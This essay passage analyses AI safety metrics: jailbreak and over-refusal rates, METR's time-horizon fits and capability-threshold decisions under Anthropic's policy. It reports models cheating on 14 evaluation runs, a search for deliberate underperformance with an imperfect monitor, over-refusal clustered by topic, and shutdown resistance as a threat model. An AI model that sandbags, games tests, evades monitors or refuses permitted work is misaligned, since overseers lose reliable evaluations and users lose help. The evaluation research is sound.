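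Gao's test of injected instructions suggests that real systems fall between these extremes. The agent carried out the planted command in 14 cases when each case was attempted once, and in 38 when each was attempted ten times. If all the cases had been equally vulnerable, ten attempts at each would have succeeded in about 65 cases or more.

### Where the failures are

Averages over kinds of attack can also hide weaknesses. In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested defences for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model against six families of jailbreaks. On average, 84.4% of responses were safe with safety rules added to the prompt, and 84.2% were safe with a training method called RealSafe-R1. The trained model did better on five of the six families, but only 35% of its responses to the sixth were safe. With rules in the prompt, at least 66% of responses to every family were safe. An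 attacker who picks a family at random would succeed about 16% of the time against either model, but one who knows each model's weakest family would succeed about 65% of the time against the trained model and 34% of the time against the one with rules.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a public ranking that averages five benchmarks. Four contain harmful requests. On three of those, the 81 models passed an average of 92% to 94% of prompts, which leaves little room to tell the models apart. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, still showed much variation.

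HarmBench itself measures a mixture of abilities. Stewart and colleagues more accurately predicted which prompts a model would pass when they assumed it had three separate abilities rather than a single ability to refuse. These covered direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Of the 398 prompts they analysed, 100 concern copyright and 56 concern chemical and biological harm. If HarmBench makes up a fifth of the overall score, those 56 prompts account for less than 3% of that score. A model could get much worse at refusing them without falling far in the ranking.

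Over-refusal also clusters by topic. In SSP-Bench's tests, models refused an average of 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts in a set about demographic groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. One user may therefore be refused constantly even if most users never are.

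The same overall refusal rate can also hide differences in consistency. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of Anonto and colleagues' harmless prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%. The researchers compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts the model had accepted and scored how differently the model processed them. By their threshold, 41% of Mistral's refusals were seriously inconsistent with its other decisions, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The average scores were much closer, at 0.737 and 0.670, so much of that contrast depends on where the threshold was set.

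### What developers report

Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, treat complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones as separate errors. An earlier card has separate sections on violative, benign and ambiguous requests. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

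Separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests make it easier to notice when a new model has only moved along the curve. On tests of cyber-related requests to its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also had a higher over-refusal rate. Sonnet 5 may have a better trade-off, a stricter position on the old one, or some of each. Because Claude Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyberattacks, Anthropic says it deliberately accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless uses in return for a wider safety margin.

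A model with a low overall over-refusal rate can still respond poorly in some areas. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but also some regressions in how they respond to users who discuss suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in refusing harmful requests. A reader also needs to know how often each model refuses legitimate security work to tell whether the trade-off improved.

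### The case for a combined score

When neither model is better on both rates, the reader has to choose between them. Some uses require deciding in advance how to weigh the two rates, such as reinforcement learning, which needs a single reward. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that search the web before they answer. On potentially harmful requests, a safe response earns a helpfulness score from 1 to 4 and an unsafe one earns a penalty.

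The size of the penalty for an unsafe result determines how much risk of harm is worth taking. Suppose an outright refusal earns 1 and a fully helpful safe answer earns 4, leaving aside a further reward for safe searches. With a penalty of 2, attempting the full answer earns more on average than refusing whenever the chance of an unsafe result is below 50%. With a penalty of 26, that chance must be below 10%. Zhan and colleagues combine safety and helpfulness for training but report them separately.

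A combined score is also useful for searching through many candidates. *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) blends eight specialised versions of a model into one, choosing the proportions with the highest predicted average score over five areas, including safety, which is measured with HarmBench. A person could not compare thousands of possible blends by reading five separate scores for each.

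An equal-weight average of the two refusal rates also has an advantage over either rate alone, because a model that refuses everything or answers everything scores no higher than 50%. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can rank overall safety and that this is sometimes enough, but they object to using it as evidence about a particular behaviour. For example, Jeong and colleagues' predictions for blends of Gemma-2-9B ranked the overall averages almost correctly (rank correlation 0.94), but their predictions for mathematics alone had a correlation of −0.24 with the actual scores.

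## METR's time horizon and the slope it leaves out

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. AI systems succeed less often on longer tasks, so plotting success rate against task length gives a falling curve. METR's headline figure is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this figure as the 50% time horizon. An AI with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though it usually finishes much faster than the person would.

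### Timing people and testing models

Until the autumn of 2026, METR used about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, the shortest taking a person about a second and the longest less than 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with an average of about five years' experience do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts only, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that 29% of the tasks had no usable timings, and that METR relied on an expert's estimate for these.

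The AI then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail. Reviewers check for attempts that passed without doing the task.

METR fits a logistic curve to each AI's results. If t is the length of a task, the predicted chance of success is

1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β).

When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n to keep large families from dominating the result.

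Solving for the length at which the chance of success is p gives

p horizon = h × ((1 − p) ÷ p)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon, which METR also reports, is therefore h ÷ 4^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if β is 0.5, it is a sixteenth. The 50% horizon alone gives no information about β, but the two horizons together determine the whole fitted curve.

### Two models that swapped places

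In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A month earlier, it had estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of 32 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus had a much longer 50% horizon but a slightly shorter 80% horizon.

These horizons imply a slope of about 0.58 for Opus and 0.85 for Codex-Max. The two curves cross at a task length of about 46 minutes, where both models succeed just under 75% of the time. The table gives the success rates from the formula.

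| Time the task takes a person | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 91% | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 85% | 88% |
| 46 minutes | 75% | 75% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 56% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 28% |

On these curves, Opus would fail about 85 of 1,000 five-minute jobs, and Codex-Max about 49. Of 1,000 eight-hour jobs, Opus would complete about 430 and Codex-Max about 280.

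Which model can take on longer tasks depends on how much a user loses from a failure relative to what they gain from a success. If that ratio is k, delegating a task is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above k ÷ (k + 1), which is 50% if k is 1 and 80% if k is 4. Opus can take on longer worthwhile tasks than Codex-Max if k is below about 2.9, and the order reverses above that. Ranking models by their 50% horizons therefore suits a user who loses as much from a failure as they gain from a success.

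There are good reasons to doubt this crossing. The 95% confidence interval for Opus's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR attributed the gap between Opus's 50% and 80% horizons to a flatter curve, which resulted from the model doing comparatively well on longer tasks. But as Kwa (2026) explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a two-parameter curve can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. An AI that improves only on hard tasks can get a flatter curve, and so a lower 80% horizon, without doing any worse on easy ones.

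METR later re-estimated both models using a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), and in March 2026 it corrected an error in how it fitted the curves. The December figures are therefore out of date. Whether the curves still cross depends largely on whether each model is fitted with its own slope.

### A better record and a lower horizon

The error was a penalty in the fitting program that made every curve slightly too flat. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate fell from 14.5 hours to 12. Barry's METR note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), explains the correction and tests how much other modelling choices affect the estimates.

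In one test, Barry changed Opus 4.6's record so that every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes succeeded. This made the record strictly better, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. But the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9.

This happens because the fitting method heavily penalises confident mistakes. A failure adds −ln(p) to the total penalty, where p is the predicted chance of that failure. If the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, the penalty is 0.7, but if it predicted 99.9%, the penalty is 6.9. A few odd failures on trivial tasks can therefore force the whole curve to be flatter. A flatter curve also takes longer to fall to 50%, and there were no tasks over 30 hours to show whether it should have fallen sooner. Without the odd failures, Opus 4.6's slope rises from about 0.6 to over 0.9 and the curve reaches 50% earlier. (Extrapolation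 beyond the data distorted the radiologists' AUCs in a similar way.)

The effect was large only for Opus 4.6, which was closest to the limit of what the tasks could measure. Its horizon was also sensitive to the choice of tasks. Excluding METR's public tasks cut it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

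The human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the longest times are likely to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, although Barry is very unsure how large the effect is.

### One slope for every model

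Barry also compared several kinds of curve by how well they predict results on unfamiliar tasks. For each AI, Barry removed each family of tasks in turn, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the AIs predicted best on both of Barry's error measures, so giving each AI its own slope evidently added more noise than information.

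If all AIs have the same slope, their curves never cross, so the AI with the longer 50% horizon is better at every task length, and one number is enough to rank them. Barry's figures imply a shared slope of about 0.84, which makes each AI's 80% horizon about a fifth of its 50% horizon. They also imply a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours for Opus 4.6, instead of 12.

Such a fit cannot show the December crossing, because it gives both models the same slope. Even with separate slopes, a plausible change to one figure would remove the crossing from the range of real tasks. Barry found that reasonable alternative curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. If Opus 4.5's 80% horizon had been 54 minutes instead of 27, with the other three figures unchanged, the curves would have crossed at a task length of less than a millisecond, and Opus would have been better at every real task.

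Barry's test covers the AIs as a group, so one of them may still be unusually erratic on easy tasks. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between two models with the predicted success rates of 91% and 95% on five-minute tasks, researchers would need to test each model on about 730 independent tasks. They would need fewer if both models attempted the same tasks, but METR had only about 230 tasks of all lengths.

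### Why 50% and not 99%

Kwa accepts that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. A 99% horizon would be more useful for such work, but Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be allowed to be faulty. If mistakes made 2% of them impossible, no AI could score above 98%, and every AI's 99% horizon would be zero.

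METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take to do them. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have.

In the formula, the slope has no direct effect on the 50% horizon, which is another reason for choosing 50%. If Opus 4.5's slope were 10% steeper but its 50% horizon stayed the same, its 80% horizon would rise by about a quarter and its 99% horizon would double, from 7 seconds to 14. The December figures imply a 99% horizon of 45 seconds for Codex-Max, more than six times Opus's. These numbers depend too heavily on the assumed shape of the curve to be reliable.

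A 50% horizon also hides how much a model's success rate varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. As with repeated harmful requests, retrying therefore changes the result less than it would if every attempt were independent.

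Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. In 83% of cases, an AI's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas independent attempts would have agreed in only about 60%.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that doubling a task's length always makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated a flexible curve, shared by all the AIs, that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. The curve is close to METR's straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that, on average, a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one.

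An AI therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new method substantially changed the estimates for six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some of them outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability on an abstract scale rather than in minutes. Once rescaled, these ability estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its values in minutes are wrong.

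Nguyen and Fithian checked that their curves were an improvement by using Murphy diagrams, which compare forecasts across every threshold a user might choose. Suppose a user delegates a task whenever the predicted chance of success is above q. The penalty is q for each delegated attempt that fails, and 1 − q for each attempt the user held back that would have succeeded. If q is 0.8, only the 80% horizon matters, because it separates the tasks the user delegates from those they hold back.

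A Murphy diagram plots the average loss for every q from 0 to 1. If one method has a lower loss than another at every q, it beats the other on every proper scoring rule, meaning every score that rewards forecasters for giving their true probabilities. One ROC curve can dominate another in the same way.

The diagrams in this study compare ways of estimating horizons, not AIs. Nguyen and Fithian tested two new methods against the shared-slope logistic curve on task families left out of the fitting. The new methods had lower loss at nearly every q above 0.4 and better average results on all 12 scores in the study.

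Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the three methods gave nearly the same curves, so the correction changes the chart's earlier points more than its latest ones. Both new methods use a single slope for all AIs, so two AIs' curves can't cross under either method. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between time and difficulty could become flat or steep again beyond the longest tasks in their data.

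### The trend and the single value

The growth rate of horizons is much more certain than any one AI's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

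If METR's contractors were all twice as slow as other experts, every task would appear twice as long and every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. With a doubling time of four months, a 2.3-fold error in the horizons would change the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about five months.

Errors that grow with task length would affect the trend. METR has no human timings for most of its longer tasks, so it estimates their lengths. Kwa reports a colleague's concern that systematic errors in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data to test this.

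A well-measured trend can still change. Kwa gives a long-run doubling time of six to seven months, but more recent estimates are close to four. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four models that match the past equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example of how to use an uncertain horizon estimate. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally but still concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

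### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November, it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which assesses public models' ability to do work relevant to AI research. The assessment uses both time horizons and a new index called the MCI.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly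 tenfold growth each year.

The slope matters as much at a horizon of a working week as it did for the models of 2025. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 7.7 hours with the shared slope implied by Barry's figures, but only 3.7 hours with the slope that METR's December figures implied for Opus 4.5. A manager deciding which jobs to delegate without close checking would need to know which estimate is more accurate.

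The models did much worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier work at METR had found large differences between fields, with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

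A horizon calculated from several kinds of work therefore depends on the mix. Suppose an AI succeeds on 90% of eight-hour coding tasks and 10% of eight-hour tasks that call for judgement. With equal numbers of each, its success rate at eight hours is 50%, so its 50% horizon is eight hours. If three quarters of the tasks are coding, the same AI's success rate at eight hours is 70%, so its 50% horizon is longer.

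## Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

An error in a time horizon matters most when someone uses the figure to decide whether a model is dangerous. AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that should trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. One example is the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon.

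Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, tied each level to a set of safeguards. The company committed to pause development if it couldn't put a level's safeguards in place before a model reached that level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks.

A threshold decision is a diagnostic test of a single model, and the developer can err by missing a dangerous model or by restricting a safe one.

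### Thresholds in words and in numbers

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July defines three of its four thresholds almost entirely in words. A model crosses one if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses another if it can stand in for the scarce specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. No test score determines what counts as significant or plausible, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide.

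The fourth threshold, for automated research and development (R&D), uses numbers. A company's models cross it if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed. To judge whether progress has doubled, Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

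Because progress compounds, doubling its speed squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold a year, for a combined gain of 9-fold. At double speed, the combined gain is 81-fold. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3), which is three times their normal speed.

Researchers have to speed up even more than algorithms do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast, and that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally to finding improvements. If computing power is fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, to between 4 and 9 times its old level. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 because the easiest ideas run out sooner. METR has used a tenfold speed-up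 of researchers as its own danger level, so the two organisations' limits, 2 and 10, may describe roughly the same situation. Cotra stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

### Several verdicts from the same results

The evidence about a threshold is usually a curve, and the verdict can depend on which point of the curve an evaluator uses. In November 2025, METR published a risk report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that plots the model's 50% horizon against the number of tokens it may use on each attempt. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens, its highest budget at the time. Raising the budget beyond 5 million helped only modestly, so METR thought a budget above 32 million was unlikely to change the result.

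For the smaller budgets on this plot, METR counted every unfinished run as a failure. This probably makes the early part of the curve too low, because a model that knew it was running out of tokens might have submitted what it had. Some models' scores do rise at the end of the curve, where they get a reminder to submit.

A flat curve is more reassuring than a single low measurement. Suppose two models both have a horizon of 120 minutes with 10 million tokens. One gains nothing from a larger budget, while the other gains 60 minutes with each tenfold increase. If the limit is 240 minutes, both are well below it in the test, but the second reaches it at a billion tokens. Such budgets may be realistic inside a company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the forecaster Peter Wildeford roughly guesses that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times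 as much computing power as the public does.

The same invented limit of 240 minutes shows how much other choices matter. The readings below come from METR's report, except the one for 10% success, which is extrapolated from the curve fitted in METR's December figures.

| Reading | Task length | Compared with 240 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% success | about 30 minutes | below |
| 50% success, METR's main estimate | 162 minutes | below |
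| 50% success, without seven faulty tasks | 208 minutes | below |
| 50% success, counting cheating as success | about 228 minutes | below |
| 50% success, with both changes | about 315 minutes | above |
| 50% success, best AI agent on each task | about 600 minutes | above |
| 10% success | about 2,100 minutes | above |

METR found that the model had passed 14 of 385 runs by cheating, and marked those runs as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the horizon by more than an hour, though they were less than 4% of the total.

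The reading for the best agent is too high to represent any single model, because METR picked the best agent for each task after seeing the results. It gives some idea of what many attempts could achieve if someone could reliably tell good results from bad ones.

The relevant success rate depends on the danger. If an attacker can easily check each result and try again, a 10% success rate may be enough. An AI that has to earn money and evade the police without human help would need to be much more reliable, so the 80% horizon is more relevant.

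### The point estimate and the upper bound

METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's 50% horizon ran from 75 to 350 minutes. If the threshold is 240 minutes, the model has crossed it under a rule that uses the upper end of the interval, but not under one that uses the point estimate.

The better rule depends on W, the number of needless restrictions that are as bad as one missed dangerous model. Restricting the model makes sense when P, the probability that it has actually crossed the capability threshold, is above 1 ÷ (1 + W). This cutoff corresponds to the threshold probability on a decision curve.

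If we decide that a model has crossed the threshold whenever the point estimate is above the limit, we are deciding so whenever P is more than about 50%, which suits a W of 1. If we use the upper end of a 95% interval instead, we decide so whenever P is more than 2.5%, which suits a W of 39. Other rules fall in between.

METR's interval is symmetrical in ratios, since 350 is about 2.16 times 162 and 162 is 2.16 times 75. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the rules give these results.

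| Figure compared with the limit | Value | Verdict at 240 minutes | Cost ratio it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 162 minutes | not crossed | 1 |
| Upper end of a 50% interval | 211 minutes | not crossed | 3 |
| Upper end of an 80% interval | 268 minutes | crossed | 9 |
| Upper end of a 95% interval | 350 minutes | crossed | 39 |

The probability that the true horizon is above 240 minutes comes to about 16%. Restricting the model therefore makes sense if missing a dangerous model is more than about 5.3 times as bad as restricting a safe one. (This treats a confidence interval as a statement of probability, which is reasonable only if the evaluator has no other information about the model.)

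Applying the limit to the upper bound instead of the point estimate prevents most misses but restricts many safe models. With this much measurement error, a point-estimate rule would miss about 4% of models whose true horizon is twice the limit and wrongly restrict about 4% of those whose true horizon is half the limit. An upper-bound rule would miss almost none of the models at twice the limit but wrongly restrict 58% of those at half the limit.

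These errors would probably affect several models in a row. METR notes that much of its uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, so errors for different models are highly correlated. If the tasks make one dangerous model look safe, they may do the same for its successors.

An upper-bound rule also gives developers a reason to pay for better tests, because a narrower interval makes a needless restriction less likely. But sometimes evaluators can't find an upper bound. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find one for the model's abilities. A strict upper-bound rule would have restricted the model regardless of other evidence. METR used such evidence to judge that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

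An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came close to an upper-bound rule. It allowed a model to keep the existing safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but it did not attach a probability to that phrase.

How bad a needless restriction is, compared with missing a dangerous model, also depends on what the restriction involves. If a needless pause in development is a fifth as bad as a miss, a pause is justified when P is above 17%. If needless record-keeping and outside review are only a hundredth as bad as a miss, they are justified when P is above about 1%. A single threshold for both would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Anthropic's current policy suggests that earlier thresholds with milder safeguards may be sensible for automated R&D.

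### What METR concluded about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR ultimately wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within the next six months. It considered two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire resources, maintain itself and resist shutdown without human help.

To get a cautious forecast, METR repeatedly resampled its data and calculated a horizon and a growth rate each time. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which gave a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Most other methods gave less than 20 hours, and METR judged even 20 hours too short for either danger.

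METR therefore concluded that the risk from further development on trend was low. It used something like an upper-bound rule, but the choice of rule hardly mattered, because the point estimate and the cautious forecast were both below the level METR considered dangerous. METR didn't say what horizon would have changed this conclusion.

The forecast covered only OpenAI, and METR warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend. Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon was 12 hours. Anthropic's pace was therefore close to one that METR had treated as close to the worst case for OpenAI.

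METR also relied on evidence that a horizon leaves out:

- Real-world performance: earlier agents could solve hour-long coding tasks but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. In METR's study of experienced programmers in early 2025, AI gave little or no gain in productivity.
- Longer projects: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an early version of it failed all ten attempts at two projects that METR thinks would take a person more than 20 hours.
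- Deliberate underperformance: METR looked for signs of it in 81 records of the model's written reasoning and found none.
- Assurances from OpenAI: the company said, among other things, that it had not suppressed relevant abilities or trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR didn't verify these statements.

The ten failures are weaker evidence than they look, because the fitted curve implies about a 15% chance of success on a 20-hour task, and at that rate ten independent attempts would all fail about one time in five. The search for deliberate underperformance is also limited, because METR's automated monitor caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. The real-world evidence matters more to METR's case, because it suggests that horizons overstate what a model can do outside a benchmark.

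### An estimate of 1.97 and a limit of 2

The 240-minute limit for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is invented, but Anthropic faced the same problem in 2026 with a real limit, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and more likely to be too high than too low, but the company found it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

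METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR had access to the private version of the risk report and calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

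METR then examined the period up to October, and Mowshowitz summarises its estimate as a doubling of the pace, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3. If the uncertainty is symmetrical on a log scale, the probability that the true figure is above 2 is close to 50%. A rule based only on the point estimate would then depend on the estimate's second decimal place. Anyone who considers missing a crossing clearly worse than restricting a model needlessly should act as if the model has crossed the threshold.

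This estimate also comes from a curve, an index of model capabilities over time, and it depends on which models the curve includes. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said that it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. As Zinner points out, by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research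 behind it has already happened.

The wording of the threshold implies, but doesn't state, how much worse it is to miss a crossing than to raise a false alarm. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" a doubling, which suggests a probability of at least 50%. But automation only has to be a "plausible" cause, which could mean a probability of 10% or 20%. A developer that read "plausible" as "more likely than not" would act later under the same policy.

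Crossing this threshold doesn't commit Anthropic to a pause. The company's own plans include keeping and analysing records of all critical AI development, ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and outside review of its risk reports. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its policy had always allowed this, whether or not a model had crossed a threshold.

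### Fixed limits or judgement

Numerical limits make it easier for outsiders to see when a developer breaks or changes its own rules. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of changes to its policy. In October 2024, it admitted finishing one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Nobody could have identified such a small lapse if the policy had only required regular testing. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed tests.

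A numerical threshold is ambiguous if it isn't clear what the number measures. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. By Cotra's estimate, doubling the pace may require researchers to be about ten times as productive. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace.

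Fixed thresholds can also become outdated. Anthropic's earlier policy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as a benchmark for autonomy. A year later, METR thought even a 20-hour horizon was too short for the dangers it was assessing. If a threshold in that range had triggered the strictest safeguards, it would probably have restricted models that posed little risk.

Evaluators who use judgement can consider the whole curve and evidence that isn't on it. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and its own knowledge of earlier models. It also ran a few tests of its own. No formula would combine these sensibly, but a reader who disagrees with the result has no single figure to check. Developers know this is a weakness. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out its threshold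 for automated R&D required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Outside reviewers can find mistakes in such a judgement if they see the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated R&D. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

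The public often can't check the reviewers either. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR said it didn't change its conclusions because of this review, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

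Anthropic's policy now requires an outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated R&D. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so the requirement doesn't apply if Anthropic wrongly judges a dangerous model to be below it.
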